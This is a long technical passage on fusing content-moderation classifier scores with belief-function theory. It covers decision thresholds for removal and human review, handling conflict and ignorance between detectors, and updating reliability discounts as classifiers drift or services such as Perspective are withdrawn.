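Calibration can correct an overstated belief, but it can't correct the ranking of posts. If nine related detectors outweigh a tenth that uses better information, some benign posts will rank above harmful ones. In Denœux's simulation, Dempster's rule ranked cases less accurately than the cautious rule once the features were correlated. An operator should therefore choose the combination rule that best ranks the platform's own labelled posts, and then calibrate its output.

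## Deciding to remove, allow or send to a reviewer

The fourth step turns the combined masses into an action. For the example post, Dempster's rule gave 0.735 to harmful, 0.245 to benign and 0.021 to ignorance. The operator must decide how to treat the ignorance and how sure to be before acting without human review.

### The pignistic probability

Smets dealt with the ignorance by separating belief from action. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (2013), he places beliefs at a "credal" level, where mass can stay on sets of answers, and decisions at a "pignistic" level (from *pignus*, Latin for a bet), where a probability is needed. The pignistic probability divides the mass on each set equally among its members:

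BetP(answer) = the sum, over all sets A that contain the answer, of m(A) / (number of answers in A)

For the example post under Dempster's rule, harmful keeps its 0.735 and gains half the ignorance, which gives 0.745.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews Smets's two arguments for this formula. The first is that anyone who bets at odds that don't form a probability distribution can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The second is that averaging two mass functions should also average the probabilities derived from them, and Smets proved that only equal division has this property.

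### Thresholds from the costs of errors

Let p be the probability of harm, and let C_W, C_M and C_R be the costs of a wrongful removal, a missed harm and a review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- allow: p × C_M
- remove: (1 − p) × C_W
- review: C_R

Removing a post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when p is above 1 − C_R / C_W, and allowing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when p is below C_R / C_M. Suppose the loss is 3 units for a review (C_R), 10 for a wrongful removal (C_W) and 30 for a missed harm (C_M). The platform should then remove posts with p above 0.7, allow those with p below 0.1 and review the rest. If it had no reviewers, it should remove every post with p above C_W / (C_W + C_M), or 0.25. This threshold is below 0.5 because a missed harm has a larger loss than a wrongful removal.

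When each error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of c, the thresholds are c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes this special case, known as Chow's rule. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robot decisions, uses a more general version with a separate loss for each action and outcome. It points out that these losses, not the model's confidence estimate, describe the operator's priorities. A platform can therefore set different thresholds for threats and for rudeness without changing its detectors.

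Under Chow's rule, review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error, because a calibrated choice between two labels is wrong at most half the time. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the revenue lost when users leave. They trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong, and sent those cases to reviewers. For GPT-4o mini, they report that this method cost $38, compared with $127 for accepting every decision.

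That saving is probably overstated. The cost formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the same amount for each error caught, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. The reported accuracy figures imply that 148 reviews caught about 105 of the 150 errors. Adding only the costs of the reviews and the missed errors gives a total of about $118, only slightly less than $127. Review makes more sense for content where an error costs many times as much as a reviewer's time.

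An operator who can't quantify harm can set limits on error rates instead. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others. With their detector, they allowed posts scoring below 0.031 and flagged those above 0.80. Conformal methods can add statistical guarantees to such limits.

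The thresholds met both budgets on 3,017 English test posts, and 13.8% of the posts went to review. When the researchers rewrote the same posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, the share sent to review rose to 29.7% and wrongful flags rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, just over their budget. Thresholds, like discounts, therefore need checking for each language.

### The example post at a removal threshold of 0.7

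The three rules below use the same discounted masses from detectors A, B and C. The numbers are for harm, and the action follows from the pignistic probability:

| Rule | Belief | Pignistic probability | Plausibility | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.756 | Remove |
| Cautious | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.717 | Review |
| Yager | 0.213 | 0.571 | 0.929 | Review |

The choice of combination rule alone determines whether the post goes to a reviewer. The interval from belief to plausibility is 0.02 wide under Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between classifiers, but 0.72 wide under Yager's rule, which treats that conflict as ignorance.

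If the true probability of harm is 0.677, removing the post has an expected loss of 3.23 units and reviewing it has a loss of 3, so removing it instead of reviewing it adds only 0.23. If the probability is 0.571, the expected loss from removal is 4.29, which is 1.29 more than review. Posts with these three scores have a single true rate of harm, so at most one of the three probabilities is right. An operator can estimate that rate from labelled posts and calibrate the combined output, which makes the action depend much less on the combination rule.

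A platform could also use belief or plausibility instead of the pignistic probability. For each action, the pessimistic criterion in Denœux's review counts the mass assigned to ignorance toward the worst outcome for that action. With the losses above, the platform would remove a post only if belief in harm exceeded 0.7, and allow it only if the plausibility of harm was below 0.1. The actions in the table would stay the same, but a platform using Yager's rule would send far more posts to review.

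The optimistic criterion assumes the best outcome for each action, and it would remove the example post under all three rules. It is a poor choice for moderation because, with no evidence, removing and allowing both appear to carry no loss, so the platform would never send the posts it knows least about to a reviewer. On a two-answer frame, the expected loss under the pignistic probability is exactly halfway between the losses under the optimistic and pessimistic criteria.

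The pignistic probability's main weakness is that it depends on how finely the operator divides the frame. Total ignorance gives a 0.5 probability of harm if the possible answers are harmful and benign, but 0.75 if they are hate speech, harassment, threat and benign. With the second frame, the platform would remove a post about which it has no evidence. Denœux calls the choice of frame a critical design issue that people often overlook. The operator can avoid this error by adding up the masses on a harmful-or-benign frame before dividing the ignorance.

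Equal division also makes little sense when harm is rare. If 2% of the posts in a stream are harmful, a post with no evidence should have a 2% probability of harm. Combining the masses with the prior by Dempster's rule gives that result and leaves no ignorance to divide. For the example post, which comes from a queue where half the posts are harmful, this method gives 0.740, close to the pignistic 0.745.

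### Separate routes for ignorance and conflict

When ignorance is high, the platform needs more information, such as the conversation around the post, a detector trained on its dialect or a reviewer who speaks it. If the detectors conflict, the platform already has evidence on both sides and someone has to weigh it. Another score may not help, especially if the detectors disagree because they apply different definitions.

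*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) similarly distinguishes "vacuity" (too little evidence) from "dissonance" (strong evidence for several answers) within a single classifier.

Yager's rule hides the difference. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) explains that the rule attributes conflict to ignorance on the part of the sources. Suppose two detectors don't support the language of a second post and put all their mass on ignorance, while a third returns 0.213 for harmful, 0.071 for benign and 0.716 for ignorance. The masses before normalisation are:

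| Post | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example post | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0.710 |
| Post in an unsupported language | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.716 | 0 |

Yager's rule adds the last two columns together, so it returns the same masses for both posts. A platform that kept only that result couldn't tell which post needed a translator and which needed a decision between conflicting detectors. *InfoGatherer* (2026), a paper on systems that collect evidence by asking questions, recommends tracking conflict explicitly instead of silently moving it to the whole frame. A platform can still use Yager's rule if it also stores κ.

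Bachar and colleagues made a related distinction in their prompt. Besides "yes" and "no", the language model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy's definition was. In their design, cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases with an inconclusive definition prompt changes to the policy. Repeated conflict between detectors on the same kind of post could also prompt policy changes.

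Neither conflict nor ignorance works well with a simple cut-off. Even detectors that agree produce some conflict, so the operator has to compare it with its usual level for similar scores. Combined ignorance is a product of the detectors' individual values, so one low value is enough to make it small. Checking each detector's ignorance separately is safer.

### Whether disagreement is a good reason to escalate

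Two recent studies evaluated signals for deciding which posts to send to reviewers. Yadav tested a fast commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav asked the model ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, one on overall toxicity and nine on narrower matters such as insults, threats and sarcasm.

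The study compared how well two measures of uncertainty identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. One measure was how close the overall toxicity score was to 0.5. The other, decomposition-spread, was the model's average uncertainty about six specific kinds of toxicity. Decomposition-spread had an area under the curve of 0.750, while closeness to 0.5 had an area of 0.457, slightly worse than chance.

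The order reversed when the aim was to reduce costs. Yadav set the cost of a missed harm at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5, then measured the average cost as the platform sent more or fewer comments to review. Lower figures are better:

| Comments sent to review first | Cost measure |
|---|---|
| Best possible order | 0.417 |
| Overall score closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Calibrated score closest to the removal threshold | 0.504 |
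| Highest decomposition-spread | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Calibrated score closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |

By the threshold formulas, these costs make review worthwhile between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Review lowers the expected cost most at 0.167, the removal threshold for a platform without reviewers. When raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review. The overall score did well only because the model was miscalibrated, so that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated probability of about 0.24, which is within the range where review is worthwhile. Yadav therefore recommends that operators with calibrated probabilities send reviewers the posts for which an automatic decision has the highest expected cost.

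The study treats the share of raters who object as the probability of harm, although a split vote may reflect different values rather than a 50% chance of error. Decomposition-spread lost its advantage on a second dataset, about hate speech. It measures uncertainty across one model's answers, so it is only indirect evidence about conflict between separate classifiers.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, did look at disagreement between decisions. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4 nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked each to keep or remove a post and explain why. They then sorted 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset by whether at least four copies agreed and whether the explanations were similar. Human disagreement is on a scale from 0 to 1:

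| Explanations | Decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

Human annotators disagreed most when the copies raised similar considerations but reached different decisions. Using all four groups to find the most disputed posts gave an area under the curve of 0.72, compared with 0.66 when using only the split in the votes. The pattern held with two other base models, but the advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same prompt.

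Escalating every disagreement would have sent 76% of these posts to reviewers, whereas escalating only the last group would have sent 13%. But human disagreement differed only modestly between the last two groups, and the study didn't measure whether the automatic decisions were wrong. If Yadav is right that disputed posts are often not the ones where errors are costly, Wawer and Chudziak's method is better suited to finding posts that need a value judgement than to saving money.

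Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps catch actual errors. They ran one detector on the English and mixed-language versions of each post, and sent the post to review if the resulting actions differed. Compared with using the mixed-language version alone, this reduced the share of hateful posts allowed from 1.1% to 0.3% and wrongful flags from 10.4% to 4.6%, but increased reviews from 29.7% to 35.5%. The reduction in errors justifies the extra reviews, though a real platform wouldn't have the English original and would need to translate the post first.

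These results support using expected cost to decide whether a post needs review, and ignorance and conflict to decide what kind of review it gets. Accounting for conflict can also improve the cost estimate. If only 60% of posts with a combined probability of 0.745 and unusually high conflict are harmful, the operator should use 0.60 to calculate the expected cost for those posts.

### Reviewers also disagree

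The cost formulas assume that a reviewer's decision resolves the case. *The Gray Area* tested a similar assumption on 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities over the five years to November 2022. It found that 13.5% of cases were disputed, meaning that at least two moderators took opposite actions. Of the disputed entries, 54% involved only humans and 46% at least one bot.

In many of the disputes involving bots, humans were simply correcting a bot's mistake. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, 95% of its actions were removals, and humans usually restored the post. One keyword filter for racism removed a comment in which a user jokingly called himself a "europoor". Disputes between humans were harder to resolve. Llama 70B, a language model given each community's rules, had an F1 score of 0.59 on disputes involving bots but only 0.51 on disputes between humans,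 which is about what guessing would achieve.

The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and many were political, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. Still, reviewers' mistakes can change the thresholds considerably. If reviewers misjudge 10% of harmful posts and 10% of benign posts, the range for review shrinks from 0.1–0.7 to 0.14–0.5 at the earlier costs of 3, 10 and 30. The platform should then remove the example post under all three combination rules, because the expected cost of a reviewer's mistake exceeds what the review would otherwise save.

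A second reviewer can reduce such mistakes but adds work. When one human moderator reversed another in the Reddit logs, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 more days of experience. That fits the practice of sending difficult cases to senior staff, though it doesn't prove that the senior moderator was right.

### Shared errors that never reach a reviewer

If every detector makes the same mistake, conflict is low and the combined probability is far from the review range, so the platform acts automatically. Take the earlier pair of detectors that each miss 10% of harmful posts. For every 1,000 harmful posts, the results are:

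| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors catch the post | 810 | 846 |
| Only one catches it | 180 | 108 |
| Both miss it | 10 | 46 |

The correlated pair misses more than four times as many posts but disagrees less often, so an operator who judged the system by how often its classifiers disagree would think the correlated pair was better. Sending every disagreement to a reviewer would catch the 108 posts in the middle row but none of the 46 in the row below, because both classifiers' evidence favors benign for those posts. The cautious rule would make the platform less confident about them, but it couldn't turn that evidence into evidence for harm.

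In Wawer and Chudziak's table, human disagreement averaged 0.59 when the copies agreed for similar reasons and 0.34 when they agreed for different reasons. Agreement may therefore be more trustworthy when the reasons differ, so comparing the reasons could be a partial check. However, the similar-reasons group had only 41 posts.

Reviewing a random sample of the posts on which detectors agree can show how common shared errors are, but finding each error this way takes many reviews. Suppose 2% of a stream is harmful and each detector in the correlated pair also wrongly flags 10% of benign posts, with the same correlation. About 0.11% of the posts that both detectors pass are harmful, so reviewing 10,000 of them would find about 11. User reports and appeals can direct reviewers to more of these errors because they can flag a post even when the detectors agree.

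## Updating discounts as classifiers drift

The fifth step keeps the discount rates up to date. Each rate comes from a detector's record on past posts, and that record can go out of date for four reasons, which call for different repairs:

| Cause of drift | What goes out of date | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| New language and targets | The posts in the labelled sample | Label recent posts |
| Policy change | The labels | Relabel stored posts under the new rules |
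| Model update | The scores | Rescore stored posts |
| Withdrawal of a service | The detector | Replace it and refit every rate |

### New language and targets

Words gain and lose hateful meanings. "Gammon", for example, went from meaning a cut of ham to being a British political insult. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful terms spanning more than a century, cites earlier studies in which classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

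Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models and moderation services on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 scores of most models fell on hateful posts and rose on the others. These are some of the scores on hateful posts:

| System | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Perspective | 0.494 | 0.443 |
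| OpenAI moderation | 0.065 | 0.063 |

These figures probably overstate the drift, because F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are. FLAN-T5-small apparently labelled every post non-hateful, and its F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.671 to 0.828. That implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 30%. This change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63. GPT-4o's scores on the two classes imply that it caught roughly 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of non-hateful posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. An operator who tracked F1 would have discounted GPT-4o too heavily and for the wrong kind of error.

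In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new words using 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used an established word or a recent coinage with the same meaning. Six of the 20 systems changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Rankings on fixed benchmarks such as HateCheck did not predict which systems performed best under change over time. Their correlations with the year-by-year results were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero.

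Drift can also affect one kind of harm while the stream as a whole looks the same. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments and compared its validation data with comments from 2017. They set an alarm threshold for each of several monitors:

| Monitor | Change | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text (distance between distributions) | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
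| Average uncertainty | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments that attack an identity | +0.0325 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | +0.0123 | 0.005 | Yes |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a global monitor isn't enough. Their threshold for it was lenient, though, since it didn't trigger even when they switched to a different dataset of adversarial hate speech (0.28). More importantly, the two monitors that detected the shift relied on human annotations, while the three that missed it used only the text or the classifier's scores. A platform without fresh labels would have had only those three. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not be immediately available in live use and suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models.

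A platform that owns its detector can retrain it instead of discounting it. In the same study, an update on 800 examples, chosen mainly from likely errors, raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. A random balanced set of the same size raised it only to 85.0%. The retrained detector needs a new record because it is a new version.

### Policy changes and silent updates

A policy change can immediately make a detector less accurate, even if the posts and the model stay the same. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, each labeled with one of four risk levels. One policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of these posts, so a detector that had matched every old label would have been right on only 80% of posts under the new policy. The share of labels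 that change may be lower for other content, because the researchers chose a topic with subtle boundaries. Some posts may also have only moved between risk levels.

Lu and colleagues propose a system that classifies a post by the labels of similar past cases, so adapting it to a new policy requires relabelling the cases but no retraining. A platform can likewise relabel the stored posts in its calibration sample and recalculate every detector's error rates from the scores it already has. Reviewers need to relabel carefully, because *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, found that people also misjudge cases when a small clause changes the correct answer.

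Vendors can change a model without telling customers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 text prompts that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Scores for the output of one text-generation method changed substantially within months, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the change. OpenAI, by contrast, states in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibration.

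Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that researchers rescore regularly. A platform could rescore a few hundred stored posts every day. Because the posts stay the same, a score change larger than the model's normal random variation means the service has changed. This check needs no labels, but it can't detect new slang because the posts are old. Requesting a dated model version, where the vendor still offers one, keeps the model from changing for a while. OpenAI lists one such version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, in its *omni moderation information for developers*.

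### The closure of Perspective

A classifier's withdrawal is the most abrupt change, and many platforms now face it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can still compare other systems with it. They consider no existing alternative a full replacement. Detoxify covers seven languages against Perspective's 18, OpenAI's endpoint has fixed categories and a model that can change without a change of name, and guard models such as Llama Guard leave the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt.

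A platform that uses Perspective should score its own labelled posts with both Perspective and the replacement before the service closes, so that it can compare their errors and refit the discounts of all its detectors. After the closure, it can score new posts only with the replacement.

The software also has to treat a missing score as ignorance. If C's service closed and the platform's code recorded C's score as 0 for every post, belief in harm for the example post would be 0.64 with C's discount still at 0.2. If the code instead assigned all of C's mass to the whole frame, belief would be 0.90, the result from A and B alone. Working services can cause the same error. When a customer sends OpenAI's endpoint an image without text, the endpoint returns 0 for the categories it supports only for text, such as harassment, and that 0 is not evidence that the image is benign.

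### Updating rates from labelled posts

For detectors that remain in service, the operator can keep the rates current as follows:

1. Each week, draw a random sample from the whole stream, including posts that no detector flagged, and label it under the current policy.
2. Store every detector's score and version number with each label.
3. Estimate error rates separately for harmful and benign posts, and for each language or targeted group with enough labels.
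4. Give recent labels more weight, using a sliding window or exponential forgetting.
5. When a detector's version changes, start a new record. Rescore the stored posts to get a first estimate, and use a higher discount until recent posts confirm it.
6. Refit the discounts together and check them on labels that the fitting did not use.

A sliding window keeps only the latest labels, say 200. Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight of every old label by a constant each time a new one arrives. With a constant of 0.99, forgetting gives an estimate about as precise as a 200-label window does, but it responds faster at first. Fifty labels after a sudden change, new labels make up 25% of the window but 39% of the weight under forgetting. After 200 labels, the window has dropped all the old labels, while they still have 13% of the weight under forgetting. Forgetting is better when sudden changes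 need an early response, but a window is easier to audit.

Either method is limited by the number of labels. If a detector is right on 80% of 200 random posts, the 95% interval for its accuracy is:

±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = ±0.055

The true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Under the guessing model, in which the discount is twice the error rate, this gives a discount between 0.29 and 0.51. For C, a discount in that range would put belief in harm for the example post between 0.78 and 0.84.

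Detecting a change is harder still, because both the old and the new estimates are uncertain. Two samples of 200 labels have to differ by about 8 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The operator needs about 1,100 labels in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%. Weekly adjustments to the discounts based on 200 labels will mostly reflect sampling error.

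Separate rates require even more labels. On a stream where 2% of posts are harmful, 200 random posts include about four harmful ones, too few to estimate a miss rate. Labelling more of the high-scoring posts, as in the test for shared errors, keeps the number of labels manageable. Small groups may still need a longer window, which slows the response to drift.

Language models could supply more labels, but their mistakes tend to go in one direction. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models consistently labelled too little text as abusive and others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. If the labelling model flags too much, a detector that also flags too much will look reliable, and a more accurate one will appear to miss harm. The operator should therefore check a random sample of these labels by hand.

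### Why flagged posts are not enough

Platforms already have labels for the posts that their reviewers examine, most of which a detector or user has flagged. Using only those labels hides the harm that detectors miss. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, on a stream where 2% of posts are harmful. Then new slang appears, and it catches only 60%. For every 10,000 posts:

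| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Benign posts flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 20% |
| Harmful posts missed | 20 | 80 |

The right discount for the detector's flags has hardly changed, rising from 0.06 to 0.08, while the right discount for its "benign" labels has risen from 0.11 to 0.42. An operator needs labels on unflagged posts to detect this. One who sees only flagged posts observes the third row, may conclude that false alarms have become more common, and may then discount the detector's flags too heavily.

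If the platform stops calling an expensive detector because its discount is high, it collects no new scores from that detector and can't notice when the vendor fixes the model. To avoid this, the platform can run every detector on the random sample, whatever its current discount.

### The effect on the example post

C had a discount of 0.2 because its calibration sample contained few posts with recent slurs. Suppose new labels from the example's queue show that C's scores of 0.1 and 0.9 now point to the correct class 66% of the time, instead of the 82% implied by a discount of 0.2. The pignistic criterion then gives a discount of 0.6. C's masses for harmful, benign and ignorance change from (0.08, 0.72, 0.20) to (0.04, 0.36, 0.60). When the masses are recombined with Dempster's rule, belief in harm rises from 0.735 to 0.857 and conflict falls from 0.71 to 0.44.

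With the removal threshold of 0.7, the new discount also changes the action under two of the combination rules:

| Rule | Pignistic probability, C at 0.2 | Action | Pignistic probability, C at 0.6 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.745 | Remove | 0.873 | Remove |
| Cautious | 0.677 | Review | 0.860 | Remove |
| Yager | 0.571 | Review | 0.710 | Remove |

An update to one detector's record can therefore stop a post from going to human reviewers. That is right if C has become less accurate, but if C is the only detector that classifies the post correctly, the platform will remove a benign post without human review.

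### Estimating reliability without labels

Because labels are expensive, several methods estimate reliability from the detectors' outputs alone. In *Automatic discounting rate computation using a dissent criterion*, Klein and Colot average the sources' mass functions and discount each source by its distance from that average. The raw scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6, so the first round discounts A by 0.3, B by 0.2 and C by 0.5. They then repeat the discounting and keep the round whose combined result is closest to certainty about a single answer.

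Klein and Colot assume that "the majority opinion is the actual one". They tested their method on 100 simulated sources, some of which supported the wrong answer. It reduced conflict even when a large minority was wrong. With 50 wrong sources, every source got the same discount, and with more than 50, the method discounted the sources that were right.

The Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, is more refined. It treats the true labels as unknown and alternates between two calculations until the estimates settle. The first uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each post is harmful. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each detector's miss rate and false-flag rate, and the share of harmful posts. Unlike in simple majority voting, an accurate detector can outweigh two poor ones. However, the standard model assumes that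 the detectors' errors are independent given the true label.

Suppose a group has started using an old slur as a friendly greeting, and only C has learned the new usage. Of 1,000 posts, 500 are harmful and 500 benign, and 200 of the benign ones contain the greeting. A and B flag all 200. Apart from that, every detector mislabels 10% of posts, independently of the others. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to the flags gives:

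| | True rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, false flags | 46% | 2% |
| A and B, misses | 10% | 10% |
| C, false flags | 10% | 10% |
| C, misses | 10% | 37% |
| Share of posts that are harmful | 50% | 75% |

The model counts many of C's correct decisions as misses. A and B flag about 223 posts that C passes, and 82% of those posts are benign, but the model gives each one a probability of harm above 99.9%. If the operator set discounts from these estimates, A's and B's flags would get discount rates of about 0.02 instead of 0.51, and C's "benign" labels would get 0.41 instead of 0.11. C would then have almost no influence on the posts that A and B flag and it passes, which is where the platform needs it most.

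More unlabelled posts would not correct the wrong estimates, because they already reproduce the frequency of every combination of flags exactly. The data are equally consistent with C missing harm and with A and B sharing a blind spot. If C alone had failed to learn the new usage, its errors would still have been independent of the others', and the model would have recovered all the rates given enough posts. Label-free estimates are therefore useful for spotting one faulty detector among several independent ones, but they shouldn't be used to set discounts for detectors that may share training data.

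A few labels can settle the question if they come from posts on which the classifiers disagree. In the example, a reviewer who checked 20 of the posts that A and B flag and C passes would find about 16 benign, which would show that C is usually right on such posts. These labels can't replace the random sample for estimating overall error rates, because the operator chose only posts on which the classifiers disagree.

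### Conflict as an alarm

Rising conflict can still help an operator decide which classifiers to check. In the same example, the greeting raises the share of posts on which A and C disagree from 18% to 32%. Exactly one of the two is wrong on each of these posts, so at least one classifier must have an error rate of 16% or more. If the platform requires 85% accuracy from every classifier, the operator can conclude without any labels that at least one of the two falls short, but can't tell which.

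*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning into a general method. The method lists every combination of error rates that is logically possible given how often each classifier returned each label, and raises an alarm if none meets the required standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes that such alarms have no false positives.

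Logical alarms can miss a lot, however. In one test, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for one side or a tie. The totals proved only that one of the two graders was less than about 46% accurate on some type of verdict. GPT-4 was actually right on only about 14% of ties. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) adds that logic alone can't determine how much disagreement should raise an alarm or how large the test should be, so operators have to decide both for their own application.

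A rise in average conflict is less conclusive than such a proof, because harder posts also raise it. Conflict is more informative when the operator tracks it for each pair of detectors and each language. If detectors A and B each start to conflict more with C but not with each other, either C has changed or A and B now share an error.

Corrada-Emmanuel points out that complete agreement rules out nothing. If C also misread the greeting, all three detectors would flag those 200 posts together. Each pair would then disagree on 14% of the 1,000 posts, down from 18% before the change, even though every detector's false-flag rate had risen to 46%. If the detectors don't receive the policy as input, a policy change also leaves their scores and their conflict exactly the same. Only labels under the current policy, or outside signals such as appeals, can reveal these two kinds of drift.

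### Records that age and reviewers who tire

Between calibrations, an operator can let a detector's discount grow with time. A simple rule reduces its reliability by a fixed proportion each week:

1 − α(t) = (1 − α₀) × rᵗ

Here α₀ is the discount at the last calibration, t is the number of weeks since then and r is the share of reliability that remains after each week. This is the same as applying a small Shafer discount every week. With r at 0.95, C's discount would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 in 13 or 14 weeks. If labelling stopped, every detector's discounted mass function would slowly approach total ignorance, and pessimistic decision thresholds would send more posts to reviewers.

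The value of r is a guess unless the operator has past calibrations to fit it to, and a steady decline doesn't resemble the sudden effect of a model update. The decline works best as a reminder to recalibrate. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* argues that neither Shafer's discount nor the existing contextual version can model time-based discounting properly, and proposes three alternatives. With only two possible answers, it is probably enough to let the rates for harmful and benign posts age separately.

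Reviewers' reliability also changes, sometimes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou et al. trained systems that decide whether to classify a case or defer it to a person, taking into account the time and the person's recent record. On tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, their main version was 0.88 to 1.35 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time.

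The gain is small, and the experts were simulated. Their accuracy changed over sequences of only ten tweets and did not depend on how hard a tweet was. In a similar test on images, most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue, and withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

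Mou and colleagues point out that their system can check the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert recovers. They suggest deferring some cases just to gather feedback. A moderation platform could do this by occasionally giving reviewers posts with known correct labels at different times in their shifts. If reviewers make more mistakes late in the day, the platform can narrow the range of probabilities that it sends to them at those hours, or save difficult posts for the next morning.

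## Tests against averaging, voting and trained combiners

Dempster-Shafer theory is worth the extra work only if it does better than simpler ways of combining the same scores. A platform has four obvious alternatives. It can rely on its best single detector, average the calibrated scores, take a majority vote, or train another model on the detectors' outputs, a method called stacking. For the example post, which A, B and C scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, they compare as follows:

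| Method | Result | Labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (A) | 0.9 | Enough to rank the detectors | The ranking stays the same |
| Mean score | 0.6 | Enough to calibrate each detector | All detectors deserve equal weight |
| Majority vote | Harmful, 2 to 1 | Enough to set each detector's threshold | Most detectors are usually right, and their errors seldom coincide |
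| Stacking | Depends on the fitted weights | Posts that every detector has scored | New posts resemble the labelled ones |

At the earlier removal threshold of 0.7, a platform relying on A would remove the post, while one using the mean would send it to a reviewer.

A common stacking model is logistic regression on the detectors' log-odds:

log-odds of harm = b + w_A × log-odds(A) + w_B × log-odds(B) + w_C × log-odds(C)

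If b is 0 and every weight is 1, the regression is equivalent to Dempster's rule on undiscounted scores and gives 0.8 for the example post. On a stream where harm is rare, a nonzero b corrects for counting the prior more than once. When detectors share errors, the fitted weights fall below 1. The regression can learn both corrections from labels, while an operator using Dempster's rule has to make them separately. Unlike discounting, however, the regression doesn't cap the influence of each score, so one extreme score can still outweigh all the others.

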